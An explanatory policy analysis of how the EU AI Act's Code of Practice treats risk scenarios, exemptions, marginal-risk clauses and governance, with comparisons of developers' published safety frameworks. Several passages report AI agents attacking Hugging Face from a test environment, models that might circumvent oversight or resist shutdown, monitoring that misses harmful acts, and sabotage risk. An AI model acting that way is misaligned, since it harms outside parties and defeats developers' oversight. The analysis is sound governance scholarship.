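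Developers can easily overlook trusted-access programmes. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that tests of biological risk have mostly concerned standard releases. Trusted-access programmes have received less consistent attention, although they may materially change the risk.

Measure 4.2 covers development and internal use as well as sale. When the risk is loss of control, it may therefore require a company to stop running its own AI agents on its servers long before any launch.

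Some decisions to proceed involve judgements that no test can settle. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. The company relied mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, and said it would accept no further loss of monitoring.

A scenario can show what such a loss might lead to. In the earlier calculation, a company's agents committed eight harmful acts a day, and monitoring that caught 95 percent of them missed about 12 a month. If it caught only 80 percent, it would miss about 48. Whether 48 is tolerable is a value judgement, but the developer can no longer treat the change as a technical detail. Measure 7.5 also gives a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow as an example of the information a Model Report should contain.

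### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

A developer can qualify for lighter duties on a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer then doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the exemption applies to every identified risk, the developer can also skip updating the Model Report every six months. It doesn't have to publish summaries of its reports on the model either.

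The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In either case, the developer must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario.
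- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no other known differences, or other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in risk.

Most new flagship models will probably fail the benchmark condition, so the condition on scenarios matters most for models that are no more capable than their predecessors but reach people differently. Suppose a developer releases a smaller model that scores the same as the old one at a tenth of the price. If the scenario card lists 40 target hospitals and a budget of €20,000, the developer would have a reason to ask whether the criminals could now attack 400, which a card with only "criminals attack hospitals" on it would not provide.

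The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to write vague scenarios. A developer with nine precise cards is more likely to notice a difference, and then have to pay for outside tests, than a developer with one broad card. The incentive is stronger for reference models from before July 2025, because their developers may never have written scenarios for them. A developer that describes the old model's risks only when it wants the exemption can make the description fit the new model.

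The Code partly protects against this. A developer can claim the exemption only after identifying the new model's risks, which includes writing scenarios. The word "reasonably" should also prevent the developer from relying on a gap in its cards if a competent team would have foreseen the danger. The developer must also justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it.

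These protections work only if the office can recognise a missing scenario. It could ask for both models' cards and the dates the developer wrote them, and compare the cards with other developers' scenarios. The office might then see a broad card as a reason to refuse the exemption.

If the reference model later loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable, the developer relying on it has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. During that time, people can keep using the exempted model even though the comparison that justified its exemption no longer holds.

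### What the AI Office gets to see

The Code divides reporting between a Model Report, which the AI Office receives automatically, and records that a developer supplies on request.

| Provision | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Measure 7.2 | Why it accepts the risks, with its safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail; how it reached the decision |
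| Measure 7.3 | The results of identifying and analysing the risks, including how it searched for risks beyond the specified four, and the results of modelling, estimates and tests |
| Measure 7.6 | An updated report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks |
| Measure 10.1 | On request, detailed descriptions of tests and safeguards, and the key decisions in its risk assessment |

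None of these provisions mentions scenarios. A developer could argue that the drafters listed modelling results, estimates and test results, and would have listed scenarios too if they had wanted them in the report. On this view, the developer can tell the AI Office that its model might help criminals attack hospitals without explaining which criminals it had in mind or how many other cases it considered.

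The rest of the text suggests that developers must describe their scenarios. Measure 7.3 requires a description of "the results of their systemic risk identification and analysis". Scenarios are among those results because identification under Commitment 2 consists of a structured search for risks and the development of scenarios. The list that follows in Measure 7.3 begins with "including", which in the Code introduces only a minimum, so the absence of scenarios from the list doesn't mean that a developer may leave them out.

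Other items on the list would also be hard to report without scenarios. A developer must explain how it elicited the model's abilities, which depends on the attackers in the scenario. If it claims a model is similarly safe, it must explain why it foresees no materially different scenario. The modelling results also build on the scenarios.

The better interpretation is that a Model Report must describe the scenarios but need not include every card in full. Measure 7.3 calls for a description of results, and the Code lets developers match the level of detail to the risk. Developers would probably need more than a single sentence for each risk, but a summary of each scenario's actor, access, main steps, harm and assumptions would probably be enough.

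The AI Office can ask for the full cards because they record key decisions in the assessment, and Measure 10.1 requires signatories to be able to provide evidence of those decisions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the Commission demand any additional information it needs to check compliance with Article 55. But a request must identify the information required, so the AI Office would have to know to ask for the scenarios.

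Signatories may compile their record of key decisions only when the AI Office asks for it. This saves work, but it makes it easier for them to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards instead of recording it at the time. The Code is unclear about how long they must keep the record. The ten-year retention rule comes directly after the list of technical documents and before the paragraph on key decisions, so it may not cover the record of those decisions.

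A developer acting in good faith may deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The interim report must contain the reasons for accepting the risks, but need not contain the material Measure 7.3 requires. The AI Office could therefore learn that a developer considers the hospital risk acceptable but wait another three weeks to see the modelling, while the model is already on sale.

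After release, the developer must update its report if any condition it named under Measure 7.2 occurs. In the hospital scenario, one such condition might be a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards for more than a week. If the developer deliberately changes the model, for instance by giving it new tools, and this materially undermines its case for accepting the risks, it must reassess those risks and update the report before offering the changed model. Incidents with similar models can also trigger an update, so the attack on Hugging Face could have required updates from several companies.

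Even complete reports may be hard to compare. GovAI finds that reports on biological risks are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and formats. Martino Lena adds that the Code requires developers to justify their tiers but leaves them to judge what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points where developers have to make value judgements. Each developer would then locate its own decisions within the taxonomy.

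The choice of scenarios would be an obvious entry, since it determines which harms the developer estimates. The proposal wouldn't establish whether a choice was right, but it would let the office see, for example, that four developers had considered criminals with stolen professional accounts and a fifth had not.

### When rivals release comparable models

A marginal-risk clause in a Framework lets a developer take account of what its competitors have already released. Two summaries of the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 describe these clauses differently. According to CADE, they concern a developer that considers advancing its model's capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to a developer changing its "safety approach". The second description is broader,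 since it could include removing safeguards from a model already on sale.

According to both summaries, the AI Office would reserve the clauses for exceptional circumstances and require safeguards. Digital Magazin dates the office's report on the meeting to 3 August. None of these accounts explains what would count as exceptional.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another model instead. Suppose a rival offers a model that has no safeguards and is just as helpful to the criminals targeting hospitals. If they all switch to it, the expected damage is €10.8 million whatever the first developer does. The first developer would then lose customers by keeping its safeguards, without protecting any hospital.

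But the rival can make the same argument. If each company measures its risk against the other's unsafe model, both can report that they add no risk. The damage would be €4.5 million a year if both had safeguards that stopped three-quarters of the groups, and €10.8 million if one or both relaxed them. Once both have relaxed them, neither can reduce the damage by tightening its safeguards alone, but together they could prevent €6.3 million a year.

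The calculation also assumes that the two models are equally useful to the criminals and that the rival won't improve its safeguards next month. The developer may have little evidence for either assumption. If it responds by publishing its model's parameters, it can't take them back if the rival later improves its safeguards.

Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. A marginal-risk clause can therefore comply with the Code only as part of the acceptance criteria, and the developer has to justify why the risks from its own model remain acceptable when it uses the clause.

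Where the Code allows comparisons with other models, it limits them. A reference model for the "similarly safe" exemption must not have unacceptable risks. Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security duties if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it, but the exemption concerns only theft and unauthorised access. The AI Office's restrictive position fits these provisions well.

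A defensible clause would apply to a named scenario rather than to a whole category of risk. The developer would test the rival's model on the scenario's bottleneck, tell the AI Office what it found and restore its safeguards if the rival improved its own. It would also keep any safeguard that still worked. If the rival's model helps with hacking but not with deceiving staff, the developer has no reason to relax its safeguards against deception.

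### Who makes the decision

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles, and the Code presumes that the following arrangement is sufficient. The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, carries out the assessments and monitors how the owners manage the risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees the process, and internal auditors or similar staff assure the board that it works. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

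The Code doesn't say which of these people makes the final decision to release a model. Suppose a week before launch, the model unexpectedly solves the fourth hacking task, and the head of product, who owns the risk, proposes moving the tier's threshold to the fifth task. If the same person can also approve the launch, the tier provides little protection. The chief risk officer should be able to block the change or take it to the board committee, and the company should set these powers before anyone knows the test results.

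The AI Office would see some of this. A developer that changes a tier in its Framework must record how and why in a changelog and send the office the new version. It must also describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these rules, focusing on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification. It examines the rules' wording, context and purpose, and general principles such as proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. It also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. If the measure's purpose counts, letting product managers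 overrule the chief risk officer without leaving a record would be hard to defend, even if the organisation chart looked correct.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a similar structure in its grading criteria. It includes an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. Ideally, a dashboard or equivalent would combine all the risk information. For the hospital scenario, it could show the hardest task the model solves, how often the safeguards hold and the current estimate of added damage alongside the limit.

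These roles also need resources and some protection from pressure. Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer who has the resources for only three test runs can't find out what criminals might achieve with 100. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. The Code's example indicators include staff who feel able to raise concerns and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason not to mention that the criminals described on the card could also buy a stolen account.

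## What developers have published

The AI Office receives each signatory's full Framework and Model Reports. Everyone else has to rely on what developers publish: safety frameworks, system cards (reports that accompany a new model) and, at Anthropic, regular risk reports. These documents show fairly well which risks a company tracks and what would make it tighten its safeguards, but they contain very few scenarios.

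OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks. One is voluntary and sets out what the company considers good practice. The other explains how the company complies with the law, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Google DeepMind appears to use a single framework for both purposes.

### Six developers compared

For Meta and xAI, the table below relies on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code's measures on identifying and modelling risks. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2026), both companies have since updated their frameworks, so their entries may be out of date.

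| Developer | Risks it tracks | Rule for adding a risk | Published scenarios | Evidence it cites | Link between scenarios and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Code's four. Its voluntary framework has biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement | Five criteria in the voluntary framework, a "holistic" assessment in the legal one | None, only example capabilities for each tier | Internal research, outside experts, literature, incidents | It tests for its scenarios, but the tiers describe abilities in general terms |
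| Anthropic | The Code's four. Its voluntary policy has chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | Judgement, after consulting experts and forecasters (2025) | Risk Reports discuss threat models | Expert advice, red-teaming, outside tests | It revised a weapons threshold in 2026 to fit its threat model |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, and automated AI research with misalignment | Whether the risk could be "significant or severe" | None, though it has scenarios for each area | Internal taxonomies and expertise, outside research | A threshold is the minimum ability needed on a path to severe harm |
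| Meta (July 2025) | Cyber, chemical and biological | Plausible, catastrophic, new and irreparable | Short descriptions alongside its thresholds | Expert workshops, governments | It asks whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario |
| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | None stated | Five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but no full scenarios | Outside specialists, including RAND and SecureBio | Its models should refuse detailed help with the five steps |
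| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 | – | – | – | – |

Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Yet of these six companies, Meta came closest to including scenarios in its framework. Mistral signed the Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have a Mistral Framework that the public hasn't seen.

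The Code's influence is clearest for harmful manipulation. Anthropic left the persuasive abilities of AI models out of its 2025 policy because it considered them "not yet sufficiently understood". OpenAI dropped manipulation from its voluntary framework in April 2025 (Marchetti, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). Google DeepMind added manipulation that September, about ten weeks after the Code came out, and told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it had developed new evaluations, some with human participants. Anthropic didn't name manipulation when it launched its compliance framework in December 2025, but had done so by July 2026.

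All three developers now list the risk. OpenAI clearly does so because of legal requirements, since it wrote its second framework to meet them. The timing suggests that the Code led Google to list the risk, but doesn't prove it.

### OpenAI: two frameworks and two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its "Research Categories", which need more work before OpenAI commits to safeguards, include long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological threats.

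OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An outsider can use these criteria to predict roughly how OpenAI would treat a new risk, which most companies' frameworks don't allow.

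The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and is also the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach. The new one sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This threshold seems to come from California's law. The document lists the Code's four specified risks in wording close to the Code's, but gives no criteria for adding a fifth.

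For cyber offence, OpenAI describes three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives no more help than public resources do, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** it removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".
- **Tier 3:** it reaches the level that the voluntary framework calls "Critical", at which it can attack hardened systems without human direction.

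A model that lets five fraudsters attack 40 hospitals would probably fall into tier 2. But the tier's definition doesn't specify a number of targets, an amount of money or a success rate, so two careful testers could disagree about whether a model meets it. OpenAI has set in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but the public summary doesn't include them.

Some of its rules for handling uncertainty are cautious. It treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes acted as if the model had. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. This baseline stops the measured risk from shrinking just because rival chatbots offer the same help.

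#### The gap on manipulation

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is still developing a way to do this for manipulation. The summary has a heading for a manipulation tier but lists no tier under it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than pre-release testing.

This is reasonable for posts and videos, where the harm depends on who sees them, but less convincing for the ability to persuade someone in conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured in controlled experiments. The Code requires an estimate and risk tiers for each specified risk. Unless the unpublished Framework contains more than the summary, OpenAI isn't yet meeting those requirements for manipulation.

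It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement. The tiers describe how autonomous and deceptive a model can be, so they cover capability more than propensity. They don't cover the access OpenAI gives a model.

#### Models in development

OpenAI applies its new framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally. The concern with the internal models is that they might circumvent oversight. The Code covers development and internal use more broadly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment less than two months after the company published the framework.

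In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked that attack with preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. The company said both had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, anticipated part of this problem, noting that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical capability. A threshold without a planned response can still warn the company, but the company then has to design its response after the dangerous model already exists. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring a Framework to describe safeguards for each tier in advance.

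### Google DeepMind: thresholds that depend on unpublished scenarios

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the most direct method for deriving a threshold from a scenario. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. A developer would derive a tier from the bottleneck in a scenario in essentially the same way.

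Google says it has developed "specific scenarios" for each of its four areas, but it has published none of them, and readers can't interpret the thresholds without them. For example, a model reaches the CBRN level when it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds expected harm on a severe scale. Only someone who has read the scenarios knows who these actors are, what they are trying to make and how much time they have. Readers likewise can't tell from the definition of the cyber level whether a €60 million attack on six hospitals would be severe.

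Google describes a process for identifying risks that closely follows the Code's three steps, but it publishes only the result. It says it chose the four areas based on "early research". The Future of Life Institute criticised the same explanation in the 2025 version for not describing a method.

The April 2026 version adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. The latter is roughly a model's ability to understand its surroundings and get round basic oversight. A GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels because they trigger safeguards earlier. But the researcher objects that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, and that it's unclear which tests would show that a model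 had reached the stealth level. Google could largely resolve the first objection by giving even a rough number of deaths as a threshold. The second is harder to resolve because good tests for stealth may not exist yet.

#### Internal use and rivals' models

Google classifies cyberattacks as misuse, and for misuse it requires remaining risk to be acceptable only when it releases a model externally. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against misuse by its own staff. The attack on Hugging Face involved no misuse by staff, so a similar attack would fall under misalignment, where Google's requirements also cover high-risk internal use. But those requirements apply only once a model reaches the stealth level or one of the levels for automated AI research. A model with strong hacking skills and little stealth could attack outsiders from a test environment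 without having triggered them.

Google also considers rivals' models when it decides whether risk is acceptable. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google lists this as an ordinary consideration, but three months later the AI Office told signatories that it would reserve marginal-risk clauses for exceptional circumstances. Google may have to narrow this part of its framework or show that it uses the comparison only as supporting evidence.

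### Anthropic: from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic released five versions of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, most recently version 3.4. The February rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which cover threat models, safeguards and the overall level of risk across the company's deployed models. Anthropic (2026) says it publishes these reports every three to six months and that independent reviewers from outside the company can examine them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

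A decision from February shows why a company might want reports of this kind. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that the policy then in force required a detailed safety case once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A company that writes such a report has to explain how the model could cause harm and what would prevent that, even when nobody can tell whether the model has crossed a threshold.

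According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of the aims of scaling policies, one hope was that companies would do more to tie capabilities to threat models. Anthropic did this explicitly in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The Code likewise intends the scenario to determine the threshold. The note announcing the change doesn't describe the threat model or explain how the old threshold had missed it.

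In April, Anthropic clarified another threshold, which is met when AI compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company meant that overall AI capabilities would advance twice as fast, not that researchers would become twice as productive. If AI doubled each researcher's output but experiments still had to wait for chips, progress might speed up by only 40 percent, well short of Anthropic's threshold.

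The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed above all to be flexible. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause development and to replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. It says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but outsiders cannot hold it to that as they could to its earlier pledges.

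### Where the criteria are narrower than the Code's

Unlike the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, OpenAI's two frameworks set minimum levels of deaths and damage. The severe version of the hospital scenario costs €60 million, far below the $1 billion threshold in one framework, so it would count there only if more than 50 patients died. It would also fall far short of the voluntary framework's threshold of thousands of deaths.

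The words "single incident" exclude even more. In the invented case of the conversational model, the developer expected 14,000 additional cases of harmful dependence, but no single incident would connect them. Discrimination by recruitment software also builds up one rejected applicant at a time. OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", so in principle it could treat a slower or smaller harm as systemic, but it lists no such harm.

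Some of the other criteria require features that the Code treats as optional. In the Code, speed and irreversibility are contributing characteristics that a systemic risk may lack, but OpenAI's voluntary framework requires a risk to be immediate or irreversible, and Meta's requires it to be irreparable. OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable, which resembles a condition that the Code's drafters dropped. A novelty requirement is easier to defend because it resembles the Act's condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

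A company may use whatever criteria it likes in a voluntary policy, but using the same criteria for its duties under the Code would be a problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public accounts of their compliance frameworks do little to rule this out, since neither names a systemic risk beyond the four the Code specifies.

Companies address other harms separately. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety, election integrity and the emotional effects of AI, and uses the findings to update its rules for users. Google DeepMind handles risks outside its four areas through its general AI principles and responsibility practices. This work may be good, but neither company describes risk tiers for these harms or publicly explains why it doesn't consider them systemic. The Code requires companies to at least search for such risks.

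METR's example Framework illustrates a more open approach, in which an imaginary developer promises to describe in its model cards "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them". The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no such promise, so the public can't tell whether a company examined discrimination as a risk and excluded it for good reasons or never considered it.

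### Independent comparisons

Researchers have compared these documents in several ways, but none of these comparisons is a test of compliance. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures.

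This is good evidence that the drafters mostly asked for things that some companies already claimed to do, and weakens the objection that the Code's demands were unheard of. But a relevant passage may be a vague promise, and five companies out of more than a dozen are a minority. Stelling and colleagues say that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance. The final Code also differs from the draft they used.

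METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts how many of 12 company policies contain particular elements. It also covers Microsoft and Amazon.

| Element | Policies that contain it | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Yes | No | No |
| Eliciting a model's full capabilities | 7 of 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| How often to evaluate | 9 of 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
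| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updating the policy | 12 of 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every company describes how it will hold itself accountable and update its policy, but a third give no conditions for halting development. These counts are quick to check and hard to dispute, but they don't measure quality. A single sentence on elicitation counts as much as a detailed protocol. Some entries may also have changed with the 2026 revisions.

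The Future of Life Institute tries to judge quality. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
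| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Mistral came last of the nine. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, partly, the institute says, because it has no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to release decisions. Meta, which has not signed the Code, rose to fourth, ahead of xAI and Mistral, so a signature is a poor guide to how much a company has published about its safety work.

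The overall scores deserve some caution. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which reflects its views more than its risk management. The institute also sent companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered it, but xAI and Mistral did not, so the low grades of those two may partly reflect the lack of a response. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant to the Code, and no company got better than a B- in those areas.

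### The dispute over disclosure

One of the main reasons companies give for withholding detail is that it could help attackers. A full scenario for a biological attack would show which steps a company's experts consider hardest, and a full description of safeguards would show where they are weak. In 2024, Anthropic said its description of its planned safeguards balanced transparency against the need to protect sensitive security details. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting.

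The other reason is commercial. Even when Google DeepMind shares information with governments about a dangerous model, it reserves the right to consider what is "proprietary and sensitive". The Code allows for both reasons. Signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards.

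The commercial argument for withholding risk scenarios is weak, because a scenario about criminals and hospitals reveals nothing about how a company trains its models. The argument is stronger for test methods and safeguards, which cost money to develop and which rivals could copy.

Security is a sound reason to withhold the technical steps of an attack, but a scenario can leave those out, and Murray and colleagues have published their cyber models. OpenAI describes three tiers for CBRN, with examples, and none for manipulation, and Google calls its own manipulation level exploratory. If the danger of misuse were the main reason companies withhold details, they would publish least about biological weapons and most about manipulation. At least part of what looks like secrecy is probably unfinished work.

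Critics mostly don't ask companies to publish everything. The GovAI researcher who reviewed *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* wants Google to state when it will involve outside experts, what role they will have and what information they will receive. The Future of Life Institute asks for measurable thresholds and independent audits. In both cases, outsiders could check sensitive material without the public seeing it.

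Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes a standard summary for every Model Report. It would state which version of the model the company tested, how much access evaluators had, how they elicited the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. None of this would help an attacker. Christoph mainly wants to let regulators in other countries reuse the results, but a published version would also let researchers compare companies. To be useful for risk identification, the summary would also need a short description of the scenarios behind the tests.

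When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the industry needs transparency frameworks that hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify and assess risks. It also wanted companies to stay agile, which a fixed public list of scenarios could make harder if a company had to defend every change. A dated changelog, which companies already keep for their frameworks, would be a modest burden and would let outsiders see when a scenario appeared and what replaced it.

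For now, nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can see how many scenarios a developer has written, which attackers it imagined or which risks it considered and rejected. Most estimates of probability and harm are also unpublished, as are the test scores that would move a model into a higher tier. Outside reviewers therefore can't tell whether a company with no published scenarios has written a detailed set or a single paragraph for each risk.
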